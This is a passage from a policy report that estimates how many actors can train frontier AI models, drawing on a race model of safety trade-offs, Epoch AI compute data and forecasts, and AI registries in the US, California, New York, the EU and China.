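In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level, s, and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

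s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en, because safety can't exceed 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

The result changes with what the teams know. The following figures apply the paper's formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
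|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut back on safety in that case, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

Leading AI developers publish test scores and try each other's products, so their situation is closest to the bottom row, in which extra teams always add risk. But the model assumes one race with one winner. Real developers release new AI models every few months, and an accident at one company could make the others more careful. The model also applies only to teams with a real chance of winning, so it is a reason to count frontier developers but not people who download their AI models.

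### Limiting the number of capable actors

If risk rises with the number of capable actors, governments can try to keep that number down. Hendrycks and his co-authors make the best-known case for this. They argue that states can deter one another with threats, but that terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. They would let a technology spread freely if it favors defenders and restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. In their view, AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure meets both conditions for restriction.

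The paper proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses that identify the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were still in place, and chips could shut off automatically after crossing a forbidden border. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and block malicious users. Chips are a plausible control point because few companies can make them. The paper also reports a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests.

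But the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. This is the main objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, but compares controlling it to controlling nuclear bombs in a world where building one took less uranium every year. In that world, the authorities would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that chip controls can reduce the number of actors able to build a frontier model, but can't stop someone from running an older model on eight chips in a basement.

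Keeping the number of actors small also concentrates power. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything, could dominate its rivals and run a surveillance system that no opposition could overcome. They therefore reject a single American project to build it, and expect that China would try to sabotage one. Kembery is concerned that regulation could entrench the values of some groups at the expense of others. Bostrom concludes that reliable protection against an easily made weapon of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

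Under the formula, ten actors would be as likely to cause a disaster as a thousand actors at 0.1% each only if p rose to 9.5% for each of the ten. That is a large increase, but a disaster caused by a government that nobody can remove might last much longer than a terrorist attack. One commenter on *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* suggests dividing power inside a single project instead of among rival ones, much as a long chain of command divides control of nuclear weapons. This works only while the people in the chain can refuse an order, and AI could replace many of them.

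### Preparing for many capable actors

Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she would use it to strengthen defenses. Governments could help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports delaying the open release of new abilities to lengthen the buffer, but not trying to hold them back forever.

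Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions can gain more than a few months, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. Enforcing restrictions for longer would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and they expect the government's demands to keep growing. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, though encryption later made online banking possible. They also consider restrictions brittle, because one discovery that makes training much cheaper could leave a country unprepared if restrictions are its main defense.

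In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want several kinds of defense and say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

The weakness of this approach is that it may leave too little time to prepare. AISI puts the gap between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which is very short for replacing old software in hospitals and water plants. Toner says her strategy might fail if progress is very fast or the buffer is unusually short. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and overturn Kapoor and Narayanan's assumptions about what it can't do.

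Money and politics are also obstacles to building resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has done little to build it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that everyone invests too little because the costs fall on a few while the benefits are spread across society.

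In practice the two camps overlap. Toner accepts temporary limits on access, and Kapoor and Narayanan think such limits might help in the short run. They disagree with Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly about how long governments can keep a dangerous ability from spreading, and how much intrusion is justified in trying.

### The counts each policy needs

A policy of limiting spread requires a nearly complete list of who can train a frontier model, who holds copies of its weights and where the large chip clusters are. Missing one actor out of five could defeat the policy, since that actor might publish or sell the weights. Officials also need to know how fast the list is growing, because that determines how long the controls are worth keeping.

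Planning for resilience requires less precise information about the actors. A hospital should do much the same thing whether 20,000 or 50,000 people can run a model that breaks into hospital networks. The date when the number of actors jumps from three companies to thousands of people matters much more, because the hospital needs to be prepared by then.

Planners would also need figures that a count of actors doesn't include, such as how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many hospitals still run outdated software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists incident response and monitoring of the AI ecosystem among its research priorities for resilience. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) attributes AI risk to interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, not to separate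 actors. If so, even a perfect list of actors would leave out much of the danger, such as a fault in one widely used model that affects thousands of users who intend no harm.

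## Estimating developers from public records of models

A developer that has announced a large model has shown that it can train one, so lists of announced models are the easiest place to start a count. The largest public list is Epoch AI's database, and both main forecasts discussed below draw on it.

### How Epoch AI builds its database

In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. A model is included if it learns from data, has been trained, and is shown to exist by reliable documents. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* classes a model as "notable" if it also has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million (a threshold that rises with the cost of the most expensive models), state-of-the-art results, or similar importance. About 30% of the models qualify as notable.

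Epoch AI runs a weekly automated Google search for new models, and its staff add others by hand. Major releases usually appear in its database within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months.

Only 1,429 of the models, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Some developers publish the number. For others, staff estimate it by one of three methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes. The preferred method counts operations. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and computing the corrections takes another four, so:

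training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The second method uses chip-hours, as in the earlier H100 conversion. Training took 1.72 million A100 chip-hours, which at 40% of peak comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10%.

If the developer discloses too little for either method, staff estimate the model's compute from its test scores. For each test, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then find the compute that matches the new model's score. When Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the true figures for known models and estimating them, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. For example, Alibaba's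 Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above a threshold of 10^25.

Each record has a confidence label. "Confident" means the true figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A "Likely" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26, which includes both legal thresholds.

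### Who has passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's list of named models above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. They come from 12 developers in four countries.

| Country | Developers | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

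Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and both are American. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25, so it may have used less than 10^26. Grok 4, released in July 2025, adds a third model but no new developer. The public record therefore gives fair confidence that one developer has passed 10^26 FLOP, and much less confidence that a second has.

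The larger total is also uncertain. Epoch AI marks nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together account for 19 of the models. Counting all three as developers above 10^25 is still reasonable, since each has several models on the list and it is unlikely that every estimate is too high. Another 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. One is Kuaishou's video generator, Kling. If Kling belongs on the list, Kuaishou would be the thirteenth developer on it and the fourth from China.

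A lower threshold brings in more countries. Epoch AI found that over half of the known models above 10^23 FLOP came from the United States and a quarter from China, with 45 from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. Training compute is more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* calculates from the same database that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models.

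Extending the 10^25 FLOP count to late 2026 takes some guesswork. The 33 models appeared over about 27 months, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. At that average pace, there would be about 55 by the end of 2026. But developers released 12 of them in the first half of 2025, and at that pace there would be about 70. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, which is consistent with either estimate.

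### Two forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts by projecting the size of the largest training run in each future year. That size depends on how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, spending grows about 3-fold a year, computing per dollar 1.3-fold and duration 1.13-fold. Together, these multiply to about 4.4-fold growth a year, close to the 4.6-fold trend in training compute assumed in the forecast.

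The forecast next places all the other models relative to the largest one. Since 2010, each year has had a few models close to the largest and many far below it. The forecast keeps this shape but adjusts it for the number of models expected within a factor of ten of the largest run. The last input is the total number of notable models per year. A program then draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts how many exceed the threshold.

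Epoch AI varied three of the six inputs to make three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
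| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The forecast also gives 80% intervals, but these reflect uncertainty in only the other three inputs, so the gap between scenarios is a better guide to the uncertainty. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts of power for training in 2030. The aggressive scenario would need about 700, which is hard to believe because Epoch AI expected AI data centers to have around 100 gigawatts for all purposes.

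In its totals, Epoch AI counts a new training run once, however many versions the developer later makes from it. For example, DeepSeek V3 and R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one model.

Kumar and Manning (2025) published their forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a month earlier. They start from the total compute that developers will use for training and divide it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. For example, if 3 × 10^27 FLOP went to models that averaged 3 × 10^26 each, there would be ten models. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, both as 90% intervals. Their median forecasts for 2026 are 77 and 24, respectively.

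In both forecasts, the number of models added each year keeps growing because a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier. A threshold that moves with the frontier gives a much steadier count. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's median scenario implies about seven in 2026 by a similar definition.

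The two forecasts are fairly close for the 10^26 threshold, at 24 and about 30 models by the end of 2026. This closeness is weak confirmation, since both forecasts rely on the same historical records.

### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the 55 to 70 expected from the pace of releases. Undisclosed models could easily account for the difference, so the forecast looks reasonable.

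The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look too high. The public estimates above put only three models over that threshold, one of them doubtful. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI reports 5-fold annual growth for frontier language models, but that is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown.

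Developers have probably both stopped disclosing their largest runs and made fewer of them than expected. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A commenter there points out that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could still have used more. According to the title of an Epoch AI article cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 is not expected to repeat this.

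A model can therefore be at the frontier without having passed 10^26 FLOP. The number of models above that threshold by late 2026 is probably more than three and could be well below 24, but public evidence doesn't support a much narrower range. Epoch AI's own sensitivity test had shown that the forecast's results for the early years depended most on how many models would come close to the largest training run, and the historical trend for that number is weak.

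### Converting models into developers

The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. Dividing Kumar and Manning's figure of 77 models by 2.75 gives an estimate of 28 developers for the end of 2026.

This estimate is probably too high, because most new models come from developers already on the list. At the end of 2024, the list had 21 models from 11 developers. In the first half of 2025, it gained 12 models but only one developer, Huawei. If one in every 12 new models comes from a new developer, the 44 models that would take the list from 33 to 77 would add about four developers, for a total of about 16.

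The range for late 2026 is therefore roughly 16 to 28 developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size cost about $16 million at the March 2026 rental price, so newcomers may have arrived faster than they did in early 2025, which is a reason not to settle on the low end.

The range gets much wider over longer periods. If 235 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, the average ratio implies 85 developers, while a rate of one new developer per 12 models implies about 21. A regulator would have trouble planning a budget around a range that wide. The US government has used a different method to estimate how many companies a reporting rule would cover.

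A yearly release rate can also be used to convert between counts of models and counts of developers. *Measured from the feed* assumes that each active video-generation laboratory trains one or two models a year. For this calculation, it lowers its count of laboratories from 27 to 20, partly because companies discontinued two major products in 2026. The list of 12 may also overstate the number of active developers, since a developer stays on it after it stops training large models.

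Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier. If each developer released one or two of them a year, there would be between 7 and 16 developers. The low end is more plausible for language models, because the leading developers release more than two a year. OpenAI alone had eight models on the 10^25 list in 27 months.

### Asking forecasters for the number of frontier labs

Forecasters can also estimate the number of developers without counting models first. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 67 forecasters. In November 2025, their combined estimate was six.

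The figure of six is a forecast, not an official count, and it depends heavily on how one defines a frontier lab. But it is close to other judgments of who leads the field. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use by leading developers, for instance, cover five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Six is half the number of developers that had passed 10^25 FLOP, because that threshold is fixed while the standard for "frontier" moves.

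On a related Metaculus question, 33 forecasters gave a probability of about 86% that, before 2030, three or fewer new labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding.

### How efficiency changes who can reach a given ability

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of more efficient training methods. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that each actor gets more ability from the compute it already has. The actors with the most compute benefit too, so they usually reach a dangerous ability first and others follow.

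Suppose efficiency triples every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, so a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could reach it in just over two years. After two years, a developer that still uses 10^26 FLOP would get results that take 9 × 10^26 today. In general, if efficiency improves g-fold a year, a developer with 1/k of the compute an ability takes today could reach it after ln k ÷ ln g years.

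Estimates of g vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running open-weight models after adjustment for cheaper hardware. At the central rate, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold in two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, at which a tenfold fall would take between 15 months and just over three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found a median of about 10-fold a year, but individual cases ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". For planning, it seems sensible to assume that a tenfold fall takes two to three years, with a real chance that it happens sooner.

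Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest, because some improvements help only when the training run is large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to one such change, the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold at large scale but perhaps only 20-fold over ten years for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. The access effect is therefore probably strongest for companies close behind the leaders and weaker for a university laboratory that trains a model from scratch.

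Smaller developers can reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. The smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model.

Developers can also start from someone else's weights. *Thomson* (2026) describes models made by further training existing ones, and puts the compute for the larger version at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 5% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's database would add the compute used to train the original model. A company that counts only its own training compute can have a strong model and still be far below the threshold.

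Even a model trained from scratch can perform well with less compute than the threshold. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 used roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute but scored within about 10 percentage points of the newer GPT-4o.

Computation at run time further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer can use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the compute per answer by about a factor of ten. Conversely, users can let a model with less training reason for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that testers set widely different limits on this reasoning. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard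 mathematics problems, Epoch AI allowed models 100,000 tokens in March 2025 and a million in November. One preprint from March 2026 allowed 10 million to 100 million tokens on other tasks.

### Developers the records miss

Public databases omit models that their developers never reveal. This affects the count of models more than the count of developers, since a secret model at OpenAI or Google belongs to a company already on the list. The more serious gap is a developer with no public models, such as a state laboratory or a firm in the position High-Flyer was in before 2023. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become known. It cannot check this from announcements, but data on who owns chips can help.

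Undisclosed compute causes a larger and more measurable undercount. Of 70 notable new models in 2023, only 44 had a compute estimate. Disclosure also varies by country. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The paper mentions reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparable with larger American models. Moonshot is not among the 12 developers on the 2025 list, and without disclosure outsiders can only guess whether it has since trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

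Public records are less complete for models further from the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were both notable and had a specific compute estimate. A forecast based on notable models could miss three-quarters of these models. It may miss an even larger share of developers, because obscure models are more likely to come from organizations that have made only one or two.

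Language and subject matter also affect which developers get noticed. For its 10^25 list, Epoch AI checked two leaderboards of Chinese models, which should include the strongest ones. A weaker model announced only in Korean or Arabic would be easier to overlook. The database is most complete for text and image models made since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks its coverage of specialized fields such as audio generation is worse.

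The records can also overcount. Epoch AI treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organizations, so anyone counting corporate groups has to merge such entries by hand.

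## Registries and reporting duties

Epoch AI has to estimate the compute figures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private, but a government can order companies to disclose them. To count developers with a registry, the regulator collects the reports required by law, merges entries from the same company and counts the companies that remain. The reports can cover models that nobody has announced. But most registries cover only some of the organizations and people able to train or run dangerous systems, and several keep their contents confidential.

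### Two proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that only the companies building large AI models knew what they were building, and that even they could only guess about their rivals. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the registry proposal in detail. The two proposals are not independent, since Hadfield co-wrote both and Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated on the second.

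| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4 | Developers of models above any of several thresholds, including 10^26 FLOP |
| When | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before the public gets access, with updates twice a year |
| What they report | Size, training methods, training data and known abilities | Similar details, plus hardware, security, test results and monitoring after release |
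| Who can see it | The government, which could publish what is not a trade secret | Approved officials; the public can only check whether a model is on the list |
| Enforcement | A ban on using unregistered models, and penalties for false reports | Customers must check that a model is registered; fines depend on a developer's turnover |

A registry starting at GPT-4's level would now include at least the 12 developers on Epoch AI's 10^25 FLOP list, and probably many more, because newer models can match GPT-4 with less compute. A registry starting at 10^26 FLOP might include only one or two developers.

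McKernon and colleagues' other thresholds could add a few entries. A model would qualify if it trained on at least 10^14 tokens, about seven times as many as DeepSeek V3, or used at least 10^12 weights at once. The compute threshold drops to 10^23 FLOP for models that specialize in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that demonstrably make work in such a field easier. McKernon and colleagues chose example values that no model released before 2024 would meet. This spares developers from registering old models, but the registry would start out empty and take time to become a useful count.

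The paper considers requiring registration during development, as American regulators do for new drugs before clinical trials. It rejects this because early information is less reliable and laboratories build many experimental models that they never release. It accepts that a model can cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals the weights. But a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally would never have to register, even though a count of capable actors should include it.

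Under the paper's proposal, a developer could also register a family of models together and give full details only for the most capable versions. This would bring the number of entries closer to the number of developers. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was originally eight models, and by 2024 at least fifty models went by that name. However, the proposal makes the developer's parent company an optional detail. Counting independent decision-makers requires that detail, because without it High-Flyer and DeepSeek could appear as two unrelated companies.

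### The American survey and proposed rule

In 2024 the US government began collecting the information for such a count. President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to obtain reports from companies developing potentially dangerous general-purpose models, and from anyone who had or was acquiring a very large computing cluster. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS wanted to know how many US companies were developing these models, how many planned to, and how many had the necessary hardware.

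Under the rule, a company would have to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, if the connections between its machines carried more than 300 gigabits per second. At 10^15 operations per second for each H100, the cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 chips. At 40% of its peak, a cluster of that size could complete a reportable training run in a month:

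10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^20 FLOP per second × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

An owner of 32,000 to 100,000 H100s would have enough hardware to complete a reportable run within 90 days but would have nothing to report until it planned one. The rule would therefore have missed much of the country's latent capability, though it would have given some warning because each quarterly report had to cover plans for the next six months.

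A company with something to report would email BIS, which would send back detailed questions on security, safety tests and who held the model's weights. The company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped training large models would confirm this quarterly for seven quarters and could then stop reporting. These confirmations would make BIS's list better than Epoch AI's for counting active developers. BIS planned a separate survey for biology models above the lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

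BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The range is wide even though BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The low end is plausible because, as BIS noted, citing Rahman and colleagues' list of 81 large models, the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. The high end presumably includes companies that owned a large enough cluster but had not trained a large enough model. BIS gave no breakdown, so the figure can't be read as a count of developers.

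The survey's results might have narrowed the range, but they are confidential under the Defense Production Act, which BIS used to collect them. BIS had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had told it to write one. Several bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in December 2026, but none had become law.

### California and New York

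Two states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training run. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

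Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't create a register of developers, so an analyst would have to count the companies that publish these documents. That count would depend on each company's judgment of whether the law covers it, and could include some companies that publish voluntarily.

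New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and replaced the spending threshold with the $500 million revenue test. The law is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. That office will need to know which companies it oversees, so it may end up with a better list than California's.

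The two laws probably reach few developers. Public evidence supports counting only one or two above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models looks too high, but at the average of 2.75 models per developer it would imply about nine developers, so a range of one to nine is reasonable. The revenue test would remove few of the likely candidates, since most are very large companies or belong to one.

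### Notification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", or the potential for large-scale harm. According to guidance from the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Providers should estimate the compute before a large training run begins, so a notification could arrive before the model is finished.

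A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can contest the systemic-risk label with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. These corrections could make the EU list more accurate than one based on compute alone, but they depend on evidence about each model.

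The Commission treats every version a provider makes from the same large training run as one model, even if a later version is sold under a new name. Epoch AI's forecast used a similar rule. This rule keeps a company that releases updates every few weeks from filling the list, but outsiders may not know which releases share a training run.

### When modifying a model creates a new provider

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek V3 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2.2 million in chip rental at the March 2026 price.

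If the person modifying the model can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for those that don't. The smaller threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would cost about $54,000 to reach. Someone who modified DeepSeek V3 without being able to estimate its compute would therefore become a provider at about one-fortieth of the usual amount of compute.

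Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than even the smallest threshold. The 38-hour run on eight H100s described earlier used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, one seventy-fifth of that threshold. A run that size could weaken a small model's refusals, but the person who did it would not appear in any EU record of providers. The Commission says few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

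The rules also leave out part of the compute behind distilled models. A developer that trains on private data generated by another model must count the compute used to generate the data, but doesn't have to count the compute used to train that other model.

### The European list of models

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that the Commission had published the list.

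The Commission's AI Office probably has a working list. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which suggests that the office knows who at least some of them are.

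Even a published list might be incomplete until August 2027, the deadline for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. All 33 models on Epoch AI's list date from before August 2, 2025. The Commission acknowledges that the 2027 deadline may also cover some new releases that are versions of older models. Most of the 12 developers have probably started new training runs since August 2025, so the delay should affect a count of models more than a count of developers.

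### China's filing system

China has the largest official record, but it counts generative AI services. Providers must file with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 services by October 31, 2026. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 on June 30, 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

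Another 955 applications had registered separately by the end of October. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, says that a new service applies through the provincial office of the internet regulator, which forwards the filing to the national office. An application that draws on a model already on file only has to register locally. Most companies behind registered applications therefore shouldn't be counted as developers. A few may run their own copies of a model, which would make them able to run it independently, but the totals don't list them separately.

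The 1,245 filings come from fewer organizations, because some filed more than once. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* lists three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from Inspur, all state-affiliated companies. If every organization had filed five, the average for those three, there would be about 250 organizations. But the three are unusually large, so the real number is probably well above 250.

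Probably few of these organizations have trained a frontier model. According to MLex, those that made new filings between April and June 2025 included the delivery company Shunfeng and the phone and car maker Xiaomi. At about the same time, Epoch AI listed only three Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can file a narrow customer-service tool, and ChinaTalk describes companies rushing to deploy DeepSeek's models instead of training their own.

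The filings can also miss dangerous models. If one company files seven shopping assistants built from the same open-weight model, and another trains a model that can break into well-defended networks but uses it only in its own laboratory, the official total rises by seven and leaves out the dangerous model. A popular chatbot also counts the same as an obscure one, and the total doesn't show how many people hold copies of an open-weight model.

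For the same reason, growth in filings is a poor guide to growth in dangerous ability. China added 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. This suggests that more companies are offering AI to the public, but it doesn't show how many can train a frontier model. The names in the filings are more useful than the total, because an analyst could use them as a list of candidates and look for separate evidence of large chip purchases or training runs.

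### Whom registries miss

Reporting thresholds are probably the main reason registries undercount actors with dangerous models. DeepSeek V3's training compute was below both the European and the American thresholds, and most fine-tuning of open-weight models also falls below them. People who download a model and run it don't have to report. Registries are therefore much better suited to counting frontier developers than to counting everyone who could misuse a model.

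Revenue tests leave out companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little. A start-up could spend $163 million of its investors' money on a 10^26 FLOP training run while having no revenue. In California it would still have to publish a report when it released the model and disclose safety incidents, so the state could learn about it. Someone who counted only the risk-management frameworks would miss it.

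Each registry also covers only companies within its government's jurisdiction. The proposed US rule applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the country. It would have missed a Chinese company training a model in China. The EU has authority over that company if it offers the model in Europe, and the Chinese system covers it if it offers a service to the public in China. Adding the registries together would fill some gaps but count international companies more than once.

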